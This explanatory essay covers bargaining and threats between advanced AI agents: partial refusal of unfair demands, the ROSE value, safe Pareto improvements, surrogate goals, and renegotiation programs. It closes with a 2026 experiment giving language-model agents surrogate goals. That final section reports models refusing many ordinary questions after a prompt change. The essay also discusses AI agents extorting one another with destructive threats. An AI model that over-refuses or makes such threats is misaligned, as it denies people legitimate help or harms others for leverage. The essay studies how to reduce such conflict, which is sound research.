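The method works for threats too. Let f be the threatener's fair payoff, g its payoff if the target yields, and c its payoff if it carries out the threat. The threat does not pay as long as the target yields with a probability below

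(f − c) / (g − c)

If B demands 50 instead of 30 and threatens to destroy everything, f is 30, g is 50 and c is 0. A can therefore yield just under 60% of the time. If carrying out the threat would leave B with −40, A can yield almost 78% of the time, because each refusal hurts B more. In Samin's version of the game with two drivers, the fair payoff is 2, a driver who makes the other swerve gets 5, and a crash is worth −100. The target can safely swerve 97% of the time.

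To use the formula, A has to know B's payoffs. Suppose A yields 77% of the time because it believes B would end up with −40 if A refused, but B would actually end up with 0. B can then expect 38.5 from making the threat and only 30 without it. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to yield at all.

Refusals must also be final. If a proposer can try again after each rejection, it can start with a very greedy offer and improve it slightly each time until the responder happens to accept. Resolving to accept only a fair offer after one rejection doesn't solve the problem, because a proposer that first asks for 9 succeeds about 56% of the time and otherwise gets 5, for an average of 7.2. Samin recommends rejecting every early offer outright and leaving the decision to chance only when the other side can't make another offer. One reader replied that a rival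 may have an honest reason to return with better terms, such as learning that its alternatives are worse than it had thought. An agent that refuses to reopen talks would lose such deals, and it often can't tell them from attempts to exploit it.

### What partial refusal destroys

If everyone agrees on what is fair, nobody makes a greedy offer and partial refusal destroys nothing. But partial refusal can also cause losses when the parties honestly disagree. If A believes a 70 to 30 split is fair, B believes 50 to 50 is fair, and a refusal destroys everything, B may refuse an offer that A made in good faith, leaving both with nothing.

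- If A proposes its division, B accepts with a probability of about 50 / 70, or 0.71. A expects 50 and B expects 21.4.
- If B proposes its division, A accepts with a probability of about 30 / 50, or 0.6. Both expect 30.

If each is equally likely to make the proposal, they lose an average of 34 of the 100 in every meeting. Smaller disagreements lead to much smaller losses. If A thought it deserved 52 instead of 70, its proposal would fail only about 4% of the time.

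A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested giving each side what the other considers its fair share. A would get 50 and B would get 30, so together they would lose only 20. But neither agent's payoff would then depend on its own idea of fairness, so A could lower its opinion of what B deserves without losing anything, and could use this as a new threat. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this problem by reducing an agent's payoff when its idea of fairness is self-serving, but it destroys more of the total payoff.

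*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the idea. Each player specifies a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. If these sets change smoothly enough with the other players' actions, there is always at least one outcome in which no player feels exploited. In one example, two players would get 1 each from full cooperation, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. Each also insists that the other's payoff drop a further 0.1 for every unit its own falls below 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives them about 0.77 each, less than the 0.8 either would have received under the other's proposal.

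The agents must also see each other's demands accurately. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a game in which one player claims resources and another sees a noisy signal of the claim, then accepts or contests it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both players know each other's preferences, and a noisier signal makes it more likely. If the game is repeated, the responder can deter aggressive claims when the claimant also sees the signal, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it. A's refusals would therefore work best if B could check what A had seen.

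Agents that meet often could reduce their losses by moving towards a shared idea of fairness. But an agent that changes its idea of fairness whenever others refuse its terms gives them a reason to refuse more often. Samin would let children learn from each other this way, but he would probably not revise his own standard when dealing with aliens.

### The ROSE value

Partial refusal needs an idea of fairness to start from, and the coco value is a poor candidate. It gives each side half of the total, adjusted for what each could do to the other. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that under this rule, an agent that invents a free way to do $1,000 of harm can demand $500 for not using it.

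Diffractor traces this to the axiom that gaining an option never hurts an agent. A driver whose car has never had a steering wheel can't swerve, so everyone else gets out of the way. If the driver becomes able to swerve, others will expect the driver to do so some of the time. The extra option leaves the driver worse off, and Diffractor thinks a good solution should allow that to happen.

Diffractor first considered using an equilibrium as the disagreement point, so that each side does what is best for itself if talks fail. But a game can have many equilibria. A reader also objected that an agent free to choose any policy might choose the harmful one, so it is not obvious which threats are empty.

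In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. For two agents that can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. A coin decides which agent moves first. Suppose it is A.
2. A chooses an action, expecting B to respond in whatever way is best for B.
3. A pays B just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead. A keeps the rest, which is E<sub>A</sub>, the most that A can extract by moving first.
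4. B guarantees A this amount in return for moving to the best joint outcome overall, and keeps whatever is left.

With V for the highest possible total, averaging over the two orders gives A

V / 2 + (E<sub>A</sub> − E<sub>B</sub>) / 2

and B the rest. This has the same form as Nash's formula, but what matters is how much each agent could extract from a self-interested rival, not how badly it could hurt one.

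Diffractor proved that the ROSE value does not change if every agent gains the power to destroy any amount of the others' payoffs, up to some limit, without reducing its own payoff and while taking any other action. Suppose A uses this power to destroy 60 of B's payoff. The total falls by 60, and so does the most B could get by acting alone. E<sub>A</sub> is the difference between these two amounts, so it stays the same.

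The running example shows how this compares with the coco value. B can comply, which gives A 70 and B 30, or seize 20, which leaves each with 50. At first, A can only pay.

| What the agents can also do | Coco value, A and B | ROSE value, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| B can destroy 60 of A's payoff at no cost | 20 and 80 | 50 and 50 |
| A can set a device that retaliates only if B seizes the 20 | 70 and 30 | 60 and 40 |

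In the first row, A can extract 50, because the total is 100 and B can get 50 by seizing the 20. B can also extract 50, so they split the resources equally. The power to destroy raises B's coco value by 30 but adds nothing to its ROSE value.

The last row is a conditional threat of the kind that Diffractor says the ROSE value does not withstand. The device makes B lose 50 and A lose 10 if B seizes the 20, and does nothing if B complies. B's best response is to comply and get 30, so A can now extract 70. The formula then gives A 50 + (70 − 50) / 2 = 60. Unlike the unconditional power to destroy, the device makes one response worse for B without reducing the total that A and B could share.

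However much harm a conditional threat involves, the agent making it gains only half of the increase in what it can extract. A would still end up with 60 if a device destroyed 500 instead of 50. If both sides could build such devices without limit, the result would be close to tossing a coin to decide who gets its way.

This weakness matters for deterrence as well as extortion, since A's retaliation is itself a conditional threat. Under the ROSE value, A's threat has no effect if A can't bind itself, and recovers only half of the disputed 20 if A can. A solution that resisted every conditional threat would give B the full 20. Greater resistance to threats therefore makes the agreement harder to enforce here, unless the solution starts from a baseline that specifies who owned the 20.

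The same is true of the baker, who gets one cent under the ROSE value once the loaf exists. The baseline for that value is what each agent would do in its own interest, and the baker gains nothing by throwing the bread away.

When A and B simply divide 100 and failure has fixed consequences, making failure worse changes the ROSE division only if the earlier consequences limited what one of them could demand. If failure means war, worth 60 to A and 20 to B, B cannot ask for more than 40 and A cannot ask for more than 80, and they settle on 70 for A and 30 for B. If failure leaves both with nothing, each can ask for everything, and they divide equally. If B then makes failure worth −40 to A, they still divide equally, whereas Nash's solution would give A only 30.

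Diffractor's argument for the ROSE value is strong only when one agent can do nothing but pay. In that case, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions, including resistance to threats. When both agents can act, the axioms that would prove the same result are less natural. When value is not transferable, a single dispute can have several ROSE points, and the agents would have to bargain over which one to use.

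Diffractor tested the first attempt to extend the value to larger groups on an example in which residents share a house with a bomb. The bomb is treated as a player that loses 1 if it does not explode. The method assigned it nearly −1, but it could secure 0 by exploding, so it had no reason to accept. The second and final version averages over every order in which the players could move, and always gives each player at least what it can secure for itself.

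### When others are watching

So far, a threatener has gained nothing by carrying out a threat that failed. Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, argues that this depends on who else is watching. He contrasts extortion, in which an agent threatens to hurt someone who would rather be left alone, with brinkmanship, by which he means threatening to wreck a deal that both sides want. (Schelling used the word for deliberately running a shared risk.)

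Suppose an extortionist demands 10 from each of 20 targets, and carrying out a threat would cost it 30. One target refuses. If the extortionist punishes that target and the other 19 pay, the extortionist ends up with 160. If it does nothing and nobody pays, it gets nothing. The refusal gives the extortionist a profitable chance to make an example of the target, so the target's reputation for never yielding does not protect it. In the formula for partial refusal, the audience of other targets raises c, the threatener's payoff from carrying out the threat. Once c exceeds the fair payoff f, no policy of refusal can make the threat unprofitable.

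Potential partners avoid a party known for wrecking deals, or offer it worse terms. A partner who insists on fairness is therefore more believable, because the other side gains nothing by proving that it will walk out.

Armstrong then varies the number of agents on each side.

| Threateners and targets | Extortion | Threats to wrecks deals |
|---|---|---|
| One and one | Unclear | Much the same as extortion |
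| One and many | Effective, and hard to resist | Ineffective |
| Many and one | Ineffective, because yielding invites more | Ineffective |
| Many and many | Several stable patterns are possible | Ineffective |

A government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists is one target facing many threateners. Armstrong's example of a one-on-one contest is the Cold War, in which neither superpower could leave or ignore it and no comparably strong power was watching. A and B are in the same position, so his argument gives neither of them a general reason to yield or refuse.

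Readers tested the distinction with the example of a supermarket chain that buys only from suppliers with very low prices. Armstrong classed this as extortion, because a small supplier with one possible customer cannot walk away. The distinction seems to depend on whether the target can avoid dealing with the threatener. Two superintelligences can avoid each other if they merely have goods to trade, but not if they share a border.

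*Factors of extortion scenarios* casts more doubt on the benefits of a ruthless reputation. Carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible but also frightens off trading partners, and the essay tentatively suggests that the harm to the threatener's reputation outweighs the benefit in most cases. Targets can increase that harm by agreeing to punish anyone who extorts one of them. Agents that don't know whether they will make or face future threats all have a reason to support such an agreement, though each would rather leave the punishing to others.

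### Whether wise agents would face threats at all

Samin's expectation that capable agents will rarely receive threats is common among people who study these problems, and DiGiovanni has replied to several versions of it. Some people argue that wise agents will avoid conflict because it leaves everyone worse off. DiGiovanni answers that an agent can know this and still find the risk worth taking. If B is 70% sure that A will yield, threatening to destroy everything gets B 35 on average, compared with 30 if it makes no threat. B would regret the threat if A refused, but the decision would still have been reasonable given what B knew. Unusual preferences can also lead an agent to make the threat, since an agent that finds any share below 50 worthless has nothing to lose by it.

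DiGiovanni rejects others' argument that wise agents will refuse threats because agents that do so fare better. A theory that recommends the best choice by its own standard of expected value will not necessarily gain its followers more resources than their rivals. A therefore cannot safely assume that a superintelligence has learned not to make threats just because it has survived long enough to meet A.

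Partial refusal is a response to the possibility that agents will disagree about what is fair. DiGiovanni considers the existing proposals for limiting such clashes promising, but he sees problems with their incentives and credibility. If A's policy is to refuse B's demand 40% of the time, A commits to letting B destroy everything in those cases, even though A would always do better at that point by accepting 50. B has to believe that A will keep to the policy. Samin thinks a capable agent can simply keep to it without binding itself in advance. One reader asked Samin for a formal version of the decision theory that would lead to these policies, and another recalled Yudkowsky describing that as an open problem.

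## Reducing the damage when a threat is carried out

An agent that refuses threats, even some of the time, will sometimes meet a rival that carries one out. In the earlier model of bluffing, 8% of encounters ended this way, and A lost 70 each time. A and B could try to make these failures rarer, but they could also keep the rate at 8% and reduce the loss from each one.

To do this, they would make the same demands and refusals as before and change only what happens when bargaining fails. If the threats B carried out did A no harm, A would save an average of 0.08 × 70 = 5.6 per encounter, raising its average payoff from 63 to 68.6. A would still fall 1.4 short of its full 70 on average because of what it hands over when it yields.

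### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Agents can fail to agree on one because they disagree about what would happen without it. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give the example of two drivers heading towards each other, who could choose at random which of them swerves. If each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither wants this deal.

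Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, looked for agreements that work despite such disagreements. In their model, each player sends a delegate to play a game. The players trust their delegates' skill but cannot predict what the delegates will do. Before the game, the players can agree to restrict the delegates' options and to have them value outcomes differently than the players do. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they guarantee that every player does at least as well as under the original instructions, and sometimes better. Players can agree to such instructions without estimating how likely each outcome is.

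The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that they never choose an action when another would do better whatever the rival does. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scales of the payoffs.

For example, in the lock-in game, A and B could each lock in a demand for 60, and a clash left both with −20. Suppose they arrange that a clash instead leads to a settlement in which each receives 40 and they destroy the remaining 20, but have their delegates treat a clash as if it would still leave each of them with −20.

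| What the delegates do | Payoffs the delegates act on (A, B) | What A and B really receive |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay flexible | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Only A locks in | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| Only B locks in | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| Both lock in | −20, −20 | 40, 40 |

The delegates face the same choice as before, so in the mixed equilibrium they still clash once in 49 encounters. A and B can each expect a payoff of 49.8 instead of 48.6. The gain is much larger when agents misjudge each other. In the earlier case where a quarter of encounters ended in a clash, the average payoff rises from 32.5 to 47.5.

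If the delegates acted on the real payoffs instead, locking in would earn 60 against a flexible rival and 40 against one that had locked in. Staying flexible would earn 50 and 40 respectively. Since locking in would never earn less, both would probably do it and end up with 40, which is less than the 48.6 they could expect when a clash was ruinous. Making a clash less harmful can therefore leave both sides worse off unless they keep bargaining as if it were still ruinous.

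In a version studied by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the players make symbolic choices, and a binding contract converts each pair of choices into real actions and payments. Nobody has to misjudge the value of anything. In their game with two drivers, the contract raises each driver's payoff from −9 to −2 if they crash and from 3 to 4 if both swerve. A driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1, while the other still gets 5. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers should make the same choices as before. The extra value comes from an action that one driver would never take without compensation.

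Payments between A and B can't improve the lock-in game in this way. The 50–50 and 60–40 outcomes already use all 100, so neither can become better for both sides, and any rescaling that keeps 50 and 60 the same keeps every other payoff the same too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside investor could help. The players sell the investor a contract whose value depends on their symbolic choices. This arrangement works in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary.

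### Surrogate goals

An agent can also get this kind of protection by changing what it cares about. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines that Alice wants to survive and fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. So she adds a new goal, preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and Alice survives if he carries out that threat.

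For A and B, the method would go as follows:

1. A picks an event that does no harm to its original goals, hardly ever happens by itself, and would cost B about as much to bring about as the original threat. B's original threat was to destroy everything, which would lose B its own 30. The new event could be B burning that 30 and leaving A's 70 alone.
2. A adds the goal of preventing this event, and gives it as much weight as preventing the loss of its 70.
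3. A proves the change to B.
4. B compares the two threats. A is equally likely to yield to either, and both cost B the same to carry out, so B has no reason to prefer the harmful one. A can break the tie by making the harmless threat slightly cheaper for B or yielding to it slightly more often.

A has to yield to harmless threats as often as it yielded to harmful ones. In the model of bluffing, A yielded to 20% of threats, so a bluff gained B nothing on average. If A yielded to only 10% of harmless threats but still to 20% of harmful ones, a B that was bound to carry out its threat would get 5 on average from a harmless threat and 10 from a harmful one, so it would go back to harmful threats. If A yielded to 30% of harmless threats, each bluff would gain B 2.5 on average, and every agent that was free to bluff would do so. Baumann adds that B might punish A for making a change that makes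 threats less profitable, and the punishment would fall on A's original goals.

Surrogate goals don't save the resources that A gives up under threat. They also work only against harm that B would inflict purely for leverage. If B wants to seize 20 of A's resources for its own use, A can't redirect B to something worthless.

The method could soften retaliation as well as extortion. Suppose B came to care about some harmless event as much as about the loss of 50 that A threatens, and A threatened that event instead. The modified B would still comply whenever it put the chance of retaliation above 0.4, so deterrence would be as strong as before. If deterrence failed, the retaliation would do no harm by the standard of B's original goals. But A would have to be sure that the modified B made the decision, because a B with its original goals would gain 20 from the breach and lose nothing from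 the retaliation.

B might threaten the old goal and the new one together to increase the pressure, so Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as preventing ever larger spheres. B could then increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere. After adopting the surrogate goal, A would also want to hide it, remove it, or protect it with another surrogate, so A would need a commitment to keep the goal as it is. Baumann thinks an updateless agent could avoid this problem by following a policy of taking such threats seriously, without rewriting its goals.

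### Whether a threatener would switch targets

B may know things that A doesn't about which threat is easier to carry out. The new target may then look to A like the better one to threaten while B still prefers the old one, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. A can make the new target more attractive to B, but B then has a stronger threat and can demand more.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, puts this trade-off into a model. B aims at whichever target costs it less, and A gives up an extra amount equal to half of what B saves by switching. This is Nash's rule again, since the threat now hurts B less. Suppose the cost of each threat follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, B's threats are fully credible, and the extra concession applies in every encounter. For the case where A would lose 70 in 8% of encounters,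 the results are:

| How much cheaper the harmless threat is for B, on average | Chance that B aims at it | A's saving | A's extra concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 76% | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 92% | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Here A benefits from making the harmless target clearly cheaper. If the standard deviation and the difference in cost were both ten times as large, the chances and savings would stay the same, but the concessions would be ten times as large and A would gain nothing in any of the three cases. Baumann concludes that a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile in some circumstances, but could still be worthwhile when the threatened harm is very large.

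Baumann also worries that B may not believe that A has the new goal. Observers learn what an agent values largely from what it does, and a good surrogate goal has no effect on A's behaviour until someone makes a threat. A could avoid platinum spheres just to be convincing, but that would use up resources. Baumann proposes building AI systems whose goals others can inspect, which brings back the difficulties of verification.

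### Simulated wars and renegotiation

A and B could instead keep their goals and agree on a substitute for fighting. They could hold a lottery that gives A everything with probability 0.7, its chance of winning an ordinary war. The lottery would be worth 70 to A and 30 to B, compared with the 60 and 20 they expect from fighting. If they couldn't agree on the odds, they could run a detailed simulation of the war and accept its result. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent.

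The loser of the simulation has to honour the result. If the simulation only reproduced the odds of a real war, B could lose it and still expect 20 from fighting and nothing from peace. If it accurately predicted the outcome of the real war, B would have much less reason to fight, but both sides would have to reveal enough about their forces to make that prediction possible.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build such substitutes into programs that can read each other. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, which sets its demands, and works in three steps:

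1. It checks whether the rival's program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its ordinary program.
2. If so, it works out what the two ordinary programs would do to each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both sides propose the same improvement, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise the original outcome stands.

In an example from a research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If they can renegotiate, both keep these demands, but when the demands clash, both propose a struggle for control without doomsday devices. This outcome is still bad, but far better than setting off the device.

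Agents might not propose the same improvement, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. This set can depend on the rival's program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

The main result concerns each player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning an outcome that can't be improved for one player without making it worse for the other. Under certain beliefs, each player always does at least as well by accepting fallback outcomes that guarantee both players this much. An agent can safely offer such a fallback because, unless the rival was already getting more, it gives the rival no more than the rival could have had by giving in completely. The rival therefore gains nothing by bargaining harder in the hope of reaching the fallback.

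In one of their examples, two assistants choose a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses this, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they don't meet, each gets 0, which is what happens if each insists on its favourite slot. With renegotiation, they can fall back on the third slot, which gives each the same 1 it would have got by conceding. In the lock-in game, the fallback is the settlement of 40 each.

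The guarantee is weaker when the agents can demand any share. Giving B all 100 is also efficient, so A's lowest efficient payoff is zero. If B could respond to a failure by creating things A hates, leaving A with −40, the guarantee would protect A from that outcome. But it would not assure A of more than the zero it would get from total destruction.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

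- Both sides know all the payoffs, submit their programs independently, and can read each other's programs exactly.
- A rival that does not renegotiate treats a renegotiation program just as it would have treated the ordinary program inside it.
- If an agent adds these fallback outcomes to its set, the rival will at most add similar ones of its own. It won't withdraw anything it would otherwise have accepted.
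- When two programs promise an agent the same payoff, it chooses the one that is more open to renegotiation.
- If the shared rule has more outcomes to pick from, and all the new ones are at least as good for everyone as its earlier choice, it does not pick something worse.

The agents' predictions about each other can be badly wrong in other respects, so the result is more useful than many results about program games, which assume that the programs are already in equilibrium.

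### Keeping the demands the same

The Center on Long-Term Risk treats several of these assumptions as open questions. One is that neither side commits first. An agent that moves first might influence what its rival commits to, as in any commitment race. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but it has not yet checked this carefully.

It also questions the belief that nobody will punish an agent for being willing to renegotiate. An agent might fear that examining its rival more closely would let the rival manipulate it, and so set its demands by a crude rule such as "press harder against anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements". The Center also found a weakness in the 2024 algorithm. The algorithm offers the fallback to any rival that uses the same kind of program, so a rival loses little by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the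 offer conditional seems to solve this, but the formal work has not been done.

Choosing among rival improvements can restart the original dispute. In the lock-in game, A and B can fall back on 40 each, but both would gain by sharing the 20 that this wastes. A might propose 55 to 45, and B the reverse. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents can get stuck at the fallback even if they renegotiate repeatedly, so the method limits their losses from the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

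The most serious difficulty is that agents may demand more because they expect failure to do less damage. The Center distinguishes two promises that A could make to reassure B. A could promise to demand the same share whether or not B takes part in the scheme, or to demand only what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that B would not take part. An agent that always demands 60, but would have demanded 50 if it had not expected failure to do less damage, keeps the first promise but breaks the second. It is unclear which promise B should insist on.

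Vojtěch Kovařík, whom the Center cites on this problem, objects that people who argue for these methods usually assume, without saying so, that agents will behave as if the methods had never been invented. In his example, bandits ambush caravans, and the caravans promise to treat an unarmed demand like an armed one. A caravan gains 9 by resisting unarmed bandits and 4 by giving in to them. Against armed bandits, it loses 2 by resisting and gains 3 by giving in. Once more than half of the bandits are unarmed, a merchant does better by ordering caravans always to resist. Bandits who foresee this will stay armed. The shift to resistance need not be deliberate, since merchants whose caravans happen to resist more will prosper and others may copy them.

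Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew of this requirement, and that some agents can meet it. If an agent modifies itself at once, the new goal guides all its later decisions. Two people could also hire lawyers whose contracts pay them according to the altered payoffs. A client might then beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have no reason to listen. Oesterheld conceded that the client might pick a more aggressive lawyer in the first place. He also agreed that someone who planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years would cause trouble by training their systems differently in the meantime.

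The reply works best for a superintelligence that adopts a surrogate goal before it decides anything else about bargaining. It works less well for one whose developers spent years expecting that threats against it would be harmless. B would then have to know how those developers would have acted in a world without surrogate goals, and inspecting A's present code could not reveal that. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. If they forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

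### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. The surrogate goal was to stop a threatener from burning its own money. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were already old when the paper appeared.

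The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In one version, the company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about him, and in another it threatens to burn the same amount. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model had to recommend giving in or refusing, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario.

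They compared four methods:

- *A single prompt* explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning* gave GPT-3.5 further training on examples, so that it answered threats to burn money as it had answered ordinary threats.
- *Scaffolding* used code to prompt the model three times in separate conversations. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then translated it into an ordinary threat, and finally answered the translation.
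- *Scaffolding with a trained translator* used a version of GPT-3.5 that had practised the translation step.

Separate conversations matter in the scaffolding method because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. In the last step, the model sees only what looks like an ordinary threat.

The main measure compared how often the modified model gave in to threats to burn money with how often the original model gave in to ordinary threats, using the squared difference between the two probabilities, averaged over the scenarios. Fine-tuning matched the original most closely, with scaffolding not far behind. The single prompt did much worse on every model. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, so its scaffolding results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

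The researchers also checked for side effects. A model with this surrogate goal should not start protecting banknotes from fire when nobody is threatening anyone. They tested this on 1,216 other scenarios and estimated how far the models' choices moved:

| Method | Approximate change in choices outside threats |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | At most 1 to 5%, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5% |
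| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10% |

Scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions. It did not affect GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. Oesterheld and colleagues favour scaffolding because it matched responses to ordinary threats almost as well as fine-tuning did and changed other behaviour least.

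The task was easier than a real negotiation. Each harmless threat had an obvious harmful counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse. A real target might run its own advertisements to counter the rumours, and the equivalent response to burning money is unclear. Some models had also refused every threat in early trials, or given in to pointless ones, so the researchers had to instruct them at length about which threats deserved a concession. The experiment tested only the target's side, so no threatener had to decide whether it believed in the surrogate goal or whether to aim at it.
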